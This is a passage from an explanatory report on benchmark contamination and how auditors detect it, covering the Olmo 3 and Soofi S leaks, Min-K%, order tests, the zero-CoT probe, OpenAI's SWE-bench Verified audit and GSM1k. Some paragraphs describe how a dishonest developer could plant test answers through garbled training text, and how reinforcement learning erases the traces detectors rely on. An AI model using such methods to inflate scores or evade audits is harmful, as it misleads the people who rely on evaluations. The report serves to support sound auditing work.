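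The team labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text posed a more general problem that included the test question. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not copies.

### Close copies in the Olmo 3 data

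Every MBPP question had at least one close copy, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test questions appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. The search found no copies of MuSR questions. It used only a 1% sample of the pre-training text, so it could easily miss copies there. A question with 100 copies in that text has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

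Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower limits because they did not check less similar texts. But false alarms raise the figures, especially when a judge checks many texts for each question. If the two judges together wrongly accepted 1.4% of pairs, about 76% of problems would appear to have a copy after 100 pairs, even if none did. The hand-labelled sample is too small to rule out such a rate. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the highly similar texts were copies, far more than errors could explain. For CodeForces, a safer figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single most similar text was a copy.

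Filters that match words caught few of these copies. The researchers tried several that developers have described, including searches for matching runs of 13 tokens and strings of 50 characters. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces copies and 0.3% of the MBPP copies. All the filters combined removed 10.9% and 0.6%. This may be partly because the Olmo team had already filtered some of the data, which would have removed the most obvious copies.

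The results also depend on a broad definition of a copy. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a copy if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test question. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts pose different problems that need the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training problem asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, but the solver has to notice this, and that may be the step a test of novel reasoning is meant to measure.

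Other MBPP questions are so basic that any large collection of code will contain something similar. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line C function that gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. The 100% figure therefore reflects the simplicity of MBPP as much as the quality of Olmo 3's data.

### Training on close copies

To find out whether copies raise scores, the team split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies of one half and tested it on both. Language models wrote the close copies, such as a new murder mystery with the same chain of clues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for Olmo 3 to imitate. The last column of the table gives the score on a related benchmark, which should also rise if Olmo 3 has learned something more general.

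| Benchmark | Trained on | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing extra | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Same clues, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing extra | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | Nothing extra | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
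| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Close copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

After training on copies of half the MuSR questions, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions made almost no difference. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's questions but not at related ones. This is a problem for auditors because the usual correction, dropping the leaked questions and scoring the rest, would leave the whole gain in place.

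The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Paraphrases barely raised the score on ZebraLogic, and combining three kinds of rewriting lowered it by more than 8 points. Training on close copies of MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, so the model may simply have become better at Python. Even for MuSR, there is only weak evidence that the gain was shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Some of the MuSR gain probably came from imitating a strong teacher, since worked answers by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised the score to only about 82%.

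A further experiment used a number of copies that the team considered realistic. For an MBPP question, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were copies, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. The team therefore put four close copies of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples and trained three models on it. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse, falling from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

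This dose may not be realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widely copied, while the search had found no copies of MuSR. The copies also made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for a single benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that soft contamination makes it hard to tell how much of a rise in benchmark scores reflects better reasoning. They do not claim that the progress is illusory, and they think the contamination is probably accidental. They also warn against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because its developers published the training data. They suspect that the larger datasets used to train closed models contain more copies, but outsiders cannot check.

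### Deleted text that models can still recite

A model may be able to reproduce a text word for word even if an auditor finds no trace of it in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The team then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages exactly.

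Near copies in the original data explain most of these completions. The team found them for every passage in a random sample, with small differences that had let them through the filter. When the team deleted any text that shared a run of five tokens with a passage, the rate fell to about 1%. Much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the team found no sign that a model had composed an unpredictable passage by itself. A clean result is therefore much more convincing if the auditor has also searched for near copies.

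A dishonest developer could deliberately evade such searches. The team took texts that were newer than the models and produced as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each, for instance by replacing about half of the tokens at random. After training on the damaged versions, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original. The same method could teach a model test answers, using training data that would look like gibberish to anyone who read it. The experiment also complicates tests that examine only the model, because it shows that a model can reproduce a text that was not itself in the training data.

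### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, outsiders found rephrased test questions in the published training data of Soofi S, an open model for German and English. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the questions came from GPQA, including the Diamond set, and appeared in English and machine-translated German. The consortium that developed the model acknowledged the problem in version 3.0 of its technical report.

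The questions were in a dataset called QA-base. The consortium had intended it to contain only rephrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, to give models practice with the format of the tests. The consortium traced the mistake to the way GPQA is stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Most benchmarks there have separate parts for training and testing, but GPQA has only one, labelled "train". A program that collects the training part of every benchmark will therefore collect GPQA's test questions.

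A search for matching words would probably have missed many of the English versions, and it could not have found the German ones. Without the published data, outsiders would have had only the model's scores as evidence.

The other questions in QA-base, which are rephrased from 25 benchmarks, may also give a model an advantage over one that has not practised on them, even if no test question leaks. On MuSR, practising on copies of half the questions helped just as much with the other half.

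### Canary strings

Benchmark creators can also ask model developers not to train on their benchmark. They put a canary string, which is a long random identifier, in each file, along with a request to exclude any document that contains it. The string can also warn of contamination. It is too long and random to guess, so a model that can write it out has almost certainly trained on text that includes it.

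In 2022, Google and many outside researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that includes a canary string. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data. In 2024, users found that the base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce the string.

If a model can reproduce the canary string, that does not prove it was trained on the questions, because the string also appears in discussions of the benchmark and in code for filtering it out. Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence that the model was not trained on them, since people who copy a question to a forum seldom copy the string as well. GPQA's files keep their canary string in a separate column, so a program that extracts and rephrases only the questions omits it.

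## Testing a model for memorised questions when its training data is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so they have to look for traces of the test questions in the models themselves. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can calculate the probability the model gives to every token of any text. Closed models usually return only their answers, though they sometimes include the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

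### Token probabilities and Min-K%

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, and membership tests check for this effect. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a text and flags the text if the average is high. But predictable text also gets a high average, even if it wasn't in the training data.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to improve on this by looking only at the words the model finds hardest to predict. An unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, but a model that has trained on the text should find even those fairly likely. Their score, Min-K%, is the mean log-probability of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

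Min-K% = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum covers only those tokens and *E* is their number. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. The auditor flags a text if its score is above a chosen threshold.

The sentence "The keeper of the lighthouse named his pet heron Baxter" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. With *k* = 20, the score uses only the two least likely words. A model that has never seen the sentence might give "heron" a probability of 0.002 and "Baxter" 0.001. The natural logarithms are −6.2 and −6.9, so the score, which is their average, is about −6.6. A model that has trained on the sentence many times might give the same words 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of −1.4. A threshold of −4 would separate the two cases.

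Researchers usually rate such tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the plain average of all tokens.

Even this modest figure may be too high. Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia event articles created before 2017 as seen texts and ones created after the start of 2023 as unseen texts. A model may assign a low probability to a 2023 article just because it mentions people and events that no earlier text mentions, so the test could partly be detecting when an article was written. When *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* compared seen and unseen text from the same collection, most membership tests did little better than guessing. The Wikipedia set is still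 used, for instance to evaluate *Gap-K%* (2026), a newer test of the same kind.

Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). This makes it less reliable for benchmarks of school word problems, which use mostly common words. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score for how predictable that point in the text was, but needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

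### Comparing whole sets of questions

Dataset inference combines evidence from many questions, because a signal too weak to judge one question may become clear over a thousand. The auditor calculates several membership scores for each question in the benchmark and in a comparison set that the model cannot have been trained on. A simple classifier learns from part of the data how to weight the scores. A statistical test on the rest then checks whether the weighted scores give stronger evidence of training on the benchmark than on the comparison set. The result is meaningful only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

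*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two alternatives on 25 models. One alternative, post-hoc dataset inference, creates a comparison set by training a small model to write new endings for the benchmark's texts. The other, CoDeC, shows the model one benchmark question before another and checks whether the second becomes more predictable. An example usually helps by showing the format, but it may not help a model that already knows the benchmark. CoDeC's score is the share of questions on which the example made prediction worse, and a score above 0.8 counts as contamination.

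Only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct. One part of the study used models with public training data and sets of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half of the sets were in the training data. Ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and the post-hoc version in 12. CoDeC flagged every set, so it was right only about the 16 that were in the training data. Ordinary dataset inference did well because it had a fair comparison set. Elsewhere in the study, it gave false alarms when the comparison set differed in style or content from the set being tested. An auditor of a published benchmark seldom has a fair comparison set unless the benchmark's creators withheld a random part of their questions.

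### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no comparison set. A benchmark's public file lists the questions in a particular order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order.

1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the log-probability of the whole text.
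2. Shuffle the questions and calculate it again. Repeat this for 99 different shuffles.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds more likely than the published order, add 1, and divide by 100.

The result is a *p*-value. If the model finds the published order more likely than all 99 shuffles, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01.

This controls false alarms because, if the creators put the questions in random order, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first for a model that has never seen the file. The published order will therefore rank first by luck in only one audit in 100, on average. Easy questions can cause false alarms with Min-K%, but not with this test, because every shuffle contains the same questions.

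With 99 shuffles, though, *p* can never be lower than 0.01. A model may also like some orders for reasons unrelated to training, such as having similar questions side by side, and then a few shuffles may beat even a memorised order. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that splits the file into groups of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each group. For each group it calculates

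*s* = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders),

and a *t*-test checks whether the average *s* is above zero. The published order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle. It only has to be more likely than average in most groups.

To check the method, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. For the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, *p* was below one in a billion. For the three that appeared only once, *p* was between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed them. The test started to work reliably when a set appeared about four times.

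The auditor needs the model's log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which many closed models do not offer. The questions must also have been in random order originally, and many benchmark creators do not say whether they were. At least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, apparently fail this condition. Oren and colleagues noticed this because the test flagged those files for models that could not have seen them, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. If a developer shuffles the questions before training, or turns them into separate exercises, as with Soofi S, the test cannot detect the original order.

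Oren and colleagues applied the test to five public models and eight benchmarks. The lowest of the 38 *p*-values was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Allowing for that many tests lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0013, so they treat the finding as borderline.

### Completing questions and guessing options

Some tests need only the model's outputs. One test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest, as the older Qwen model did for more than half of MATH-500. A long, exact completion is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to produce the same names and numbers in a detailed word problem by chance. Completing a short or formulaic question is weaker evidence.

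This test depends on exact wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of questions from two benchmarks whose training questions it had certainly seen, and kept the closest of 16 attempts to complete each one. The completions scored 0.55 and 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. When they paraphrased the questions first, the scores fell to 0.21 and 0.27. A developer who trains a model on paraphrased questions would probably escape detection for the same reason.

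For multiple-choice questions, the auditor can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps little, because the question could have had many other wrong options. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly for 57% of the MMLU questions they used. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, consider such behaviour hard to explain unless the model has seen the data. The auditor has to leave out questions whose options form a pattern. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", a model can work out the fourth without having seen the question.

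### Answering without the reasoning

Modern models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This makes memorisation harder to detect, because a model that has memorised the answer can still produce a plausible derivation. In May 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed the zero-CoT probe, which makes the model answer immediately. With an open-weight model, the auditor starts the response with the words "The final answer is" and lets the model continue. With a closed model, the auditor can only instruct it to give the answer alone.

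A strong model may be able to calculate the answer without writing out the steps, so the auditor also needs matching questions that the model has not seen. Lan and colleagues used language models to reword each question and change its numbers while keeping the same solution steps. One original question asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch (160). The new version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch (270). If the model does clearly better on the originals, the auditor concludes that it has memorised answers.

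The first test used questions that two mathematics models were trained on, according to their developers. The control was GSM1k, which imitates GSM8K but came out after both models' cut-off dates. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without reasoning.

| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
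| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores by 8 to 18 points on questions the models had trained on but made no significant difference on GSM1k, so the new numbers were probably no harder than the originals. Paraphrasing removed less than half of the advantage, which makes this test much more robust than the completion test.

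Lan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each question in one half of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The probe flagged only that half.

They report each result as a "contamination confidence" *C*, which they calculate from the *p*-value of the difference between the two scores:

*B* = 1 / (−e × *p* × ln *p*) and *C* = *B* / (*B* + 1),

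where e is about 2.718. If *p* is above 0.37, *B* is set to 1 and *C* to 0.5. A *p*-value of 0.05 gives a *C* of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. These figures are easy to misread. *B* is the most that the *p*-value could possibly favour contamination, and the formula assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. *C* also says little about how bad the leak is, although the team presents it as a measure of severity, because with enough questions even a tiny difference brings it close to 1.

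So far, the probe works only for questions with numbers that the auditor can change. Its results are also less certain for closed models, which may not follow the instruction or may do hidden reasoning before they answer. Lan and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective as companies train their models to reason step by step.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known audit of closed models concerns SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores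 on the benchmark.

OpenAI became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project the task came from.

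For the wider audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model, with the option to change its approach between turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

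All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing.

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task number, and produced the problem description and the complete fix, down to the line numbers. It is very hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the task or the repair.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a description saying that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It answered with the exact fix, which makes the function stop early if either the username or the password is missing. A good programmer could guess the first half of that from the hint, but not so easily the second.
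- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a summary of a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. The official fix deleted those lines, so they were in the project's public code before the repair, and a model taking the benchmark would see them anyway. The example proves that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but is weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

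An interrogator that has the answers can leak them through its questions, as Clever Hans's questioners did through their body language, and the second judge is only a partial safeguard. Stronger evidence against leakage comes from SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI ran the same procedure and found far fewer and milder cases of contamination, with no model reproducing a complete fix. If GPT-5 had simply been feeding answers to the other models, it should have succeeded there too.

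OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of flawed tasks as well as contamination. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't include. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have depended on what a model remembered. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

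OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use the audit to correct past scores.

### How reinforcement learning hides the traces

A developer can also remove most of the evidence, perhaps without meaning to, by training the model further with reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked answers to half of the questions in six benchmarks. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on other questions and measured how well ten tests could tell the two halves apart. LiRA, the most accurate test, compares the model with another model and relies on the auditor having access to similar training data.

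| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Min-K% and two similar tests (average AUC) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Benchmark score, model with leaked questions | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Benchmark score, model without them | 38.4% | 40.5% |

After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, fewer than many developers use, Min-K% and similar tests performed close to chance. The model's score stayed high, so it had not simply forgotten the questions. Wang and colleagues put its remaining advantage over a clean model at 7.1 points, but that clean model had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same training, the advantage fell from 8.8 points to 5.0, so reinforcement learning also removed some of the benefit of having seen the questions.

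Membership tests depend on the model being more confident about questions it has seen. Reinforcement learning raises its confidence on both seen and unseen questions, but confidence can rise more on the unseen ones, which narrows the gap. The main cause of this narrowing seems to be clipping, the limit on how far one round of training can change a token's probability. The AUC of the simplest test fell by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it. Further training by imitation on clean examples did not hide the leak, so extra training alone is not enough to hide it.

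Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse order, training finished reasoning models on half of the benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, but almost all the contamination tests performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident about the other half of the questions, much as Olmo 3 improved on both halves of MuSR after practising on one. A test that looks for a difference between the halves therefore cannot detect the training.

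These results don't rule out every test. The zero-CoT probe worked on models that had been through reinforcement learning, perhaps because it compares right answers rather than general confidence. But it was not tried on the models in this study, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

### Leaks during reinforcement learning

Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning, where the model is given no reference solution and learns only from rewards for its own attempts. Min-K% has little to detect in that case. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured average AUCs of 0.49 and 0.42 for Min-K% on two models.

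Their own method, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of rewarded training to fix a model on one way of solving a problem. The auditor has the model solve a question, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. At every token of each solution, the auditor calculates the entropy, which is low if the model is almost sure of the next token and high if it is undecided:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible next tokens.

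If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model has probably repeated its earlier reasoning, and the auditor flags the question. The probabilities of the three most likely tokens are nearly enough for the calculation, so the method could work on some closed models.

Self-Critique had average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64, better than the alternatives but far from reliable for judging a single question. Two of its four benchmarks came from AIME exams and had only 30 questions each. With 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

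In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measure how a network's internal signals respond to small changes in a question. They report better detection than methods that use only the output. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Leaks during reinforcement learning may also matter less. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding test questions to a short run of reinforcement learning did not significantly change the score.

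### What a negative result can rule out

A 2026 review of 55 studies by Erfan Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith summarise, concluded that no method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Leaks that researchers plant may be easier to find than accidental ones. In a TU Wien thesis, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), none of the several techniques tested could reliably identify mathematics problems that had got into pre-training data by accident. One response is to combine tests, and *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while limiting the expected share of false alarms among the questions it flags.

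If a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak. In August 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell how weak it is. Let *α* be the share of a benchmark's questions that the model has seen and *m* the number of questions the auditor checks. Let *ρ* measure how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions. (Formally, *ρ*² is the average of (*r* − 1)² over unseen questions, where *r* is how many times likelier the observed behaviour is for a seen question than for an unseen one.) If a test gives false alarms at a rate *τ*, its chance of detecting the leak is at most

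*τ* + ½ √((1 + *α*²*ρ*²)^*m* − 1).

Suppose that a model has seen 5% of a 500-question benchmark, *ρ* is 0.5 and the auditor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so any test based on that behaviour will miss the leak at least 65% of the time.

For a particular test, the auditor can estimate the smallest share of leaked questions that it would usually find. Let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect a leak 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, the share has to be at least about

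*α* = 2.49 / (*e* √*m*).

With *e* = 0.5 and 500 questions, the smallest detectable leak is 22% of the questions. Detecting a 5% leak would take nearly 10,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks have. On a 30-question AIME paper, a leak would be detectable only if the model had seen about 27 of the questions.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much harder reinforcement learning makes it to detect a leak. The simplest test in the fragility study had an AUC of 0.75 before reinforcement learning and 0.61 after. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, those figures correspond to *e* values of about 0.98 and 0.40. On a 500-question benchmark, the smallest leak the test would usually find rises from 11% of the questions to 27%.

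These are rough figures. When Shihab and colleagues checked the second formula, it gave the wrong sample size in all nine cases that met their conditions for a fair trial, and they now prefer to simulate the whole audit in advance. They also tried to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of leaked questions, but at realistic sample sizes the guarantee was too weak to be useful.

Estimating *e* requires questions that the model has certainly seen and similar questions that it certainly has not. An outside auditor of a closed model rarely has either, but can still calculate the smallest leak the test could detect for several plausible values of *e*. The auditor can publish that range with the result, because "no evidence of contamination" means much less if the test would have missed a leak of one question in five.

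## Measuring how much leaked questions raise a score

After finding leaked questions, an auditor still has to estimate how much they raised the score. The inflation formula, *f* × (*b* − *a*), depends on *a*, the model's accuracy without the leak, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate *a* by testing the model on new questions of the same kind or altered versions of the leaked ones, or by planting questions in one model's training data and comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

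### GSM1k

By 2024, GSM8K, OpenAI's set of school word problems, had been public for three years, and the best models scored over 95% on it. To test how much of that score came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a similar set called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then discarded more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. That left 1,205 problems. Paying the annotators cost about $180,000.

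The table shows results for some of the 63 models. The last column shows results from the same test with a different prompt, whose worked examples do not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
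| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Almost every version of Phi and Mistral did better on the old questions than on the new ones, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A pattern across a whole model family is better evidence than a gap in one model's scores, because the size of that gap changes a lot with the prompt.

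A gap can also have causes other than leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with larger gaps gave the GSM8K text a higher probability, as they should if they had trained on it, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest gap but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had rewarded it for individual solution steps, and Zhang's team suspects that these rewards gave the model information about the correct reasoning. Llemma, whose published training data includes a few GSM8K questions, had almost no gap. The comparison therefore measures the effect of everything that favours the old questions, including practice on similar problems and choosing the best-scoring version of a model.

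A model that shows no gap may still have trained on leaked questions. GPT-4o's GSM1k score suggests it had at most 7 points to gain, so even a complete leak would have had little effect. Mistral Large could have gained 15 points and still showed no gap, unlike the smaller Mistral models. The team doubts that Mistral cleaned the data for its largest model only. More likely, that model had also seen some of the questions but could have solved them anyway.

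### How large a gap has to be

Few fresh sets are as large as GSM1k. Suppose a model gets 80% of 50 old problems right and 66% of 50 new ones. The gap is 14 points, and its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 50) = 0.088, or 8.8 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly −3 to 31 points. These results are compatible with no leak and with a leak accounting for more than a third of the old score. The auditor would need about 154 questions in each set to detect a true gap of 14 points four times out of five. With GSM1k, the interval for Llama 3 8B Instruct runs from about 3 to 10 points, which excludes zero.

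Running each question many times evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct for an unusually easy or hard selection of questions. Testing more models doesn't either, because they all answer the same questions, and it produces more false positives. With 63 models and a 5% threshold, about three would show a "significant" gap by chance. The GSM1k paper labels its one-tailed *p*-values as two-tailed, which makes its gaps look more certain than they are, because the two-tailed values would be twice as large.

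### Telling a leak from a harder test

If the new questions are harder than the old ones, scores will fall without any leak. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in three ways. In one, they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them to pick the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In another, they gave 14 people 15 minutes with each set. On average, they solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, in which case the drop in scores understates the effect of leaks. But with so few people, the experiment could easily miss a difference of half a problem, or about 12%.

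In the third check, models trained before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both sets. The method is good in principle, but GPT-2 XL solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, which is too few to show whether one set is harder.

A better control would be an older model that can solve a fair share of both sets. Suppose such a model scores 60% on the 50 old problems and 54% on the new ones. It has seen neither set, so its 6-point drop must come from difficulty or chance. Subtracting this from the suspected model's 14-point drop leaves 8 points. The subtraction assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores equally, which is unlikely if either model scores close to 0 or 100%. Human contestants' results can also serve as the control.

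### Competitions held after training

Mathematics competitions give auditors free new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on competitions from 2025 and plotted each model's 2024 AIME score against its 2025 AIME score. Many models were above the reference line, often by 10 to 20%, which the paper attributes to contamination.

For any one model, this is weak evidence. With 30 problems a year and scores near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference between two years is about 25 points either way. An easier exam in 2024 could also have raised every model's score. Contamination is still a plausible cause, because the older Qwen model could reproduce some of the AIME 2024 questions but none from 2025.

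New questions become less useful as models train on more recent data. The 2025 AIME took place on 6 and 12 February, so any model with later training data may have seen its questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses it alongside 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, another student competition. The paper notes that both sets reduce the risk of contamination only for models whose training data predates them. Organisers can make a set last longer by keeping it secret. A gap between public and private scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles is open to the same statistical objections.

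### Altering the questions

An auditor can change the old questions instead of writing new ones. In the invented problem about three lighthouses, the lights flash every 6, 10 and 15 seconds, so they flash together every 30. The auditor could change the numbers, or change a rule so that the first lighthouse skips every second flash, which makes the answer 60. A model reciting the original answer will still give 30. The auditor could also disguise the problem by replacing the lighthouses with buses or removing familiar terms, as Qin and Simon did with Kepler's law.

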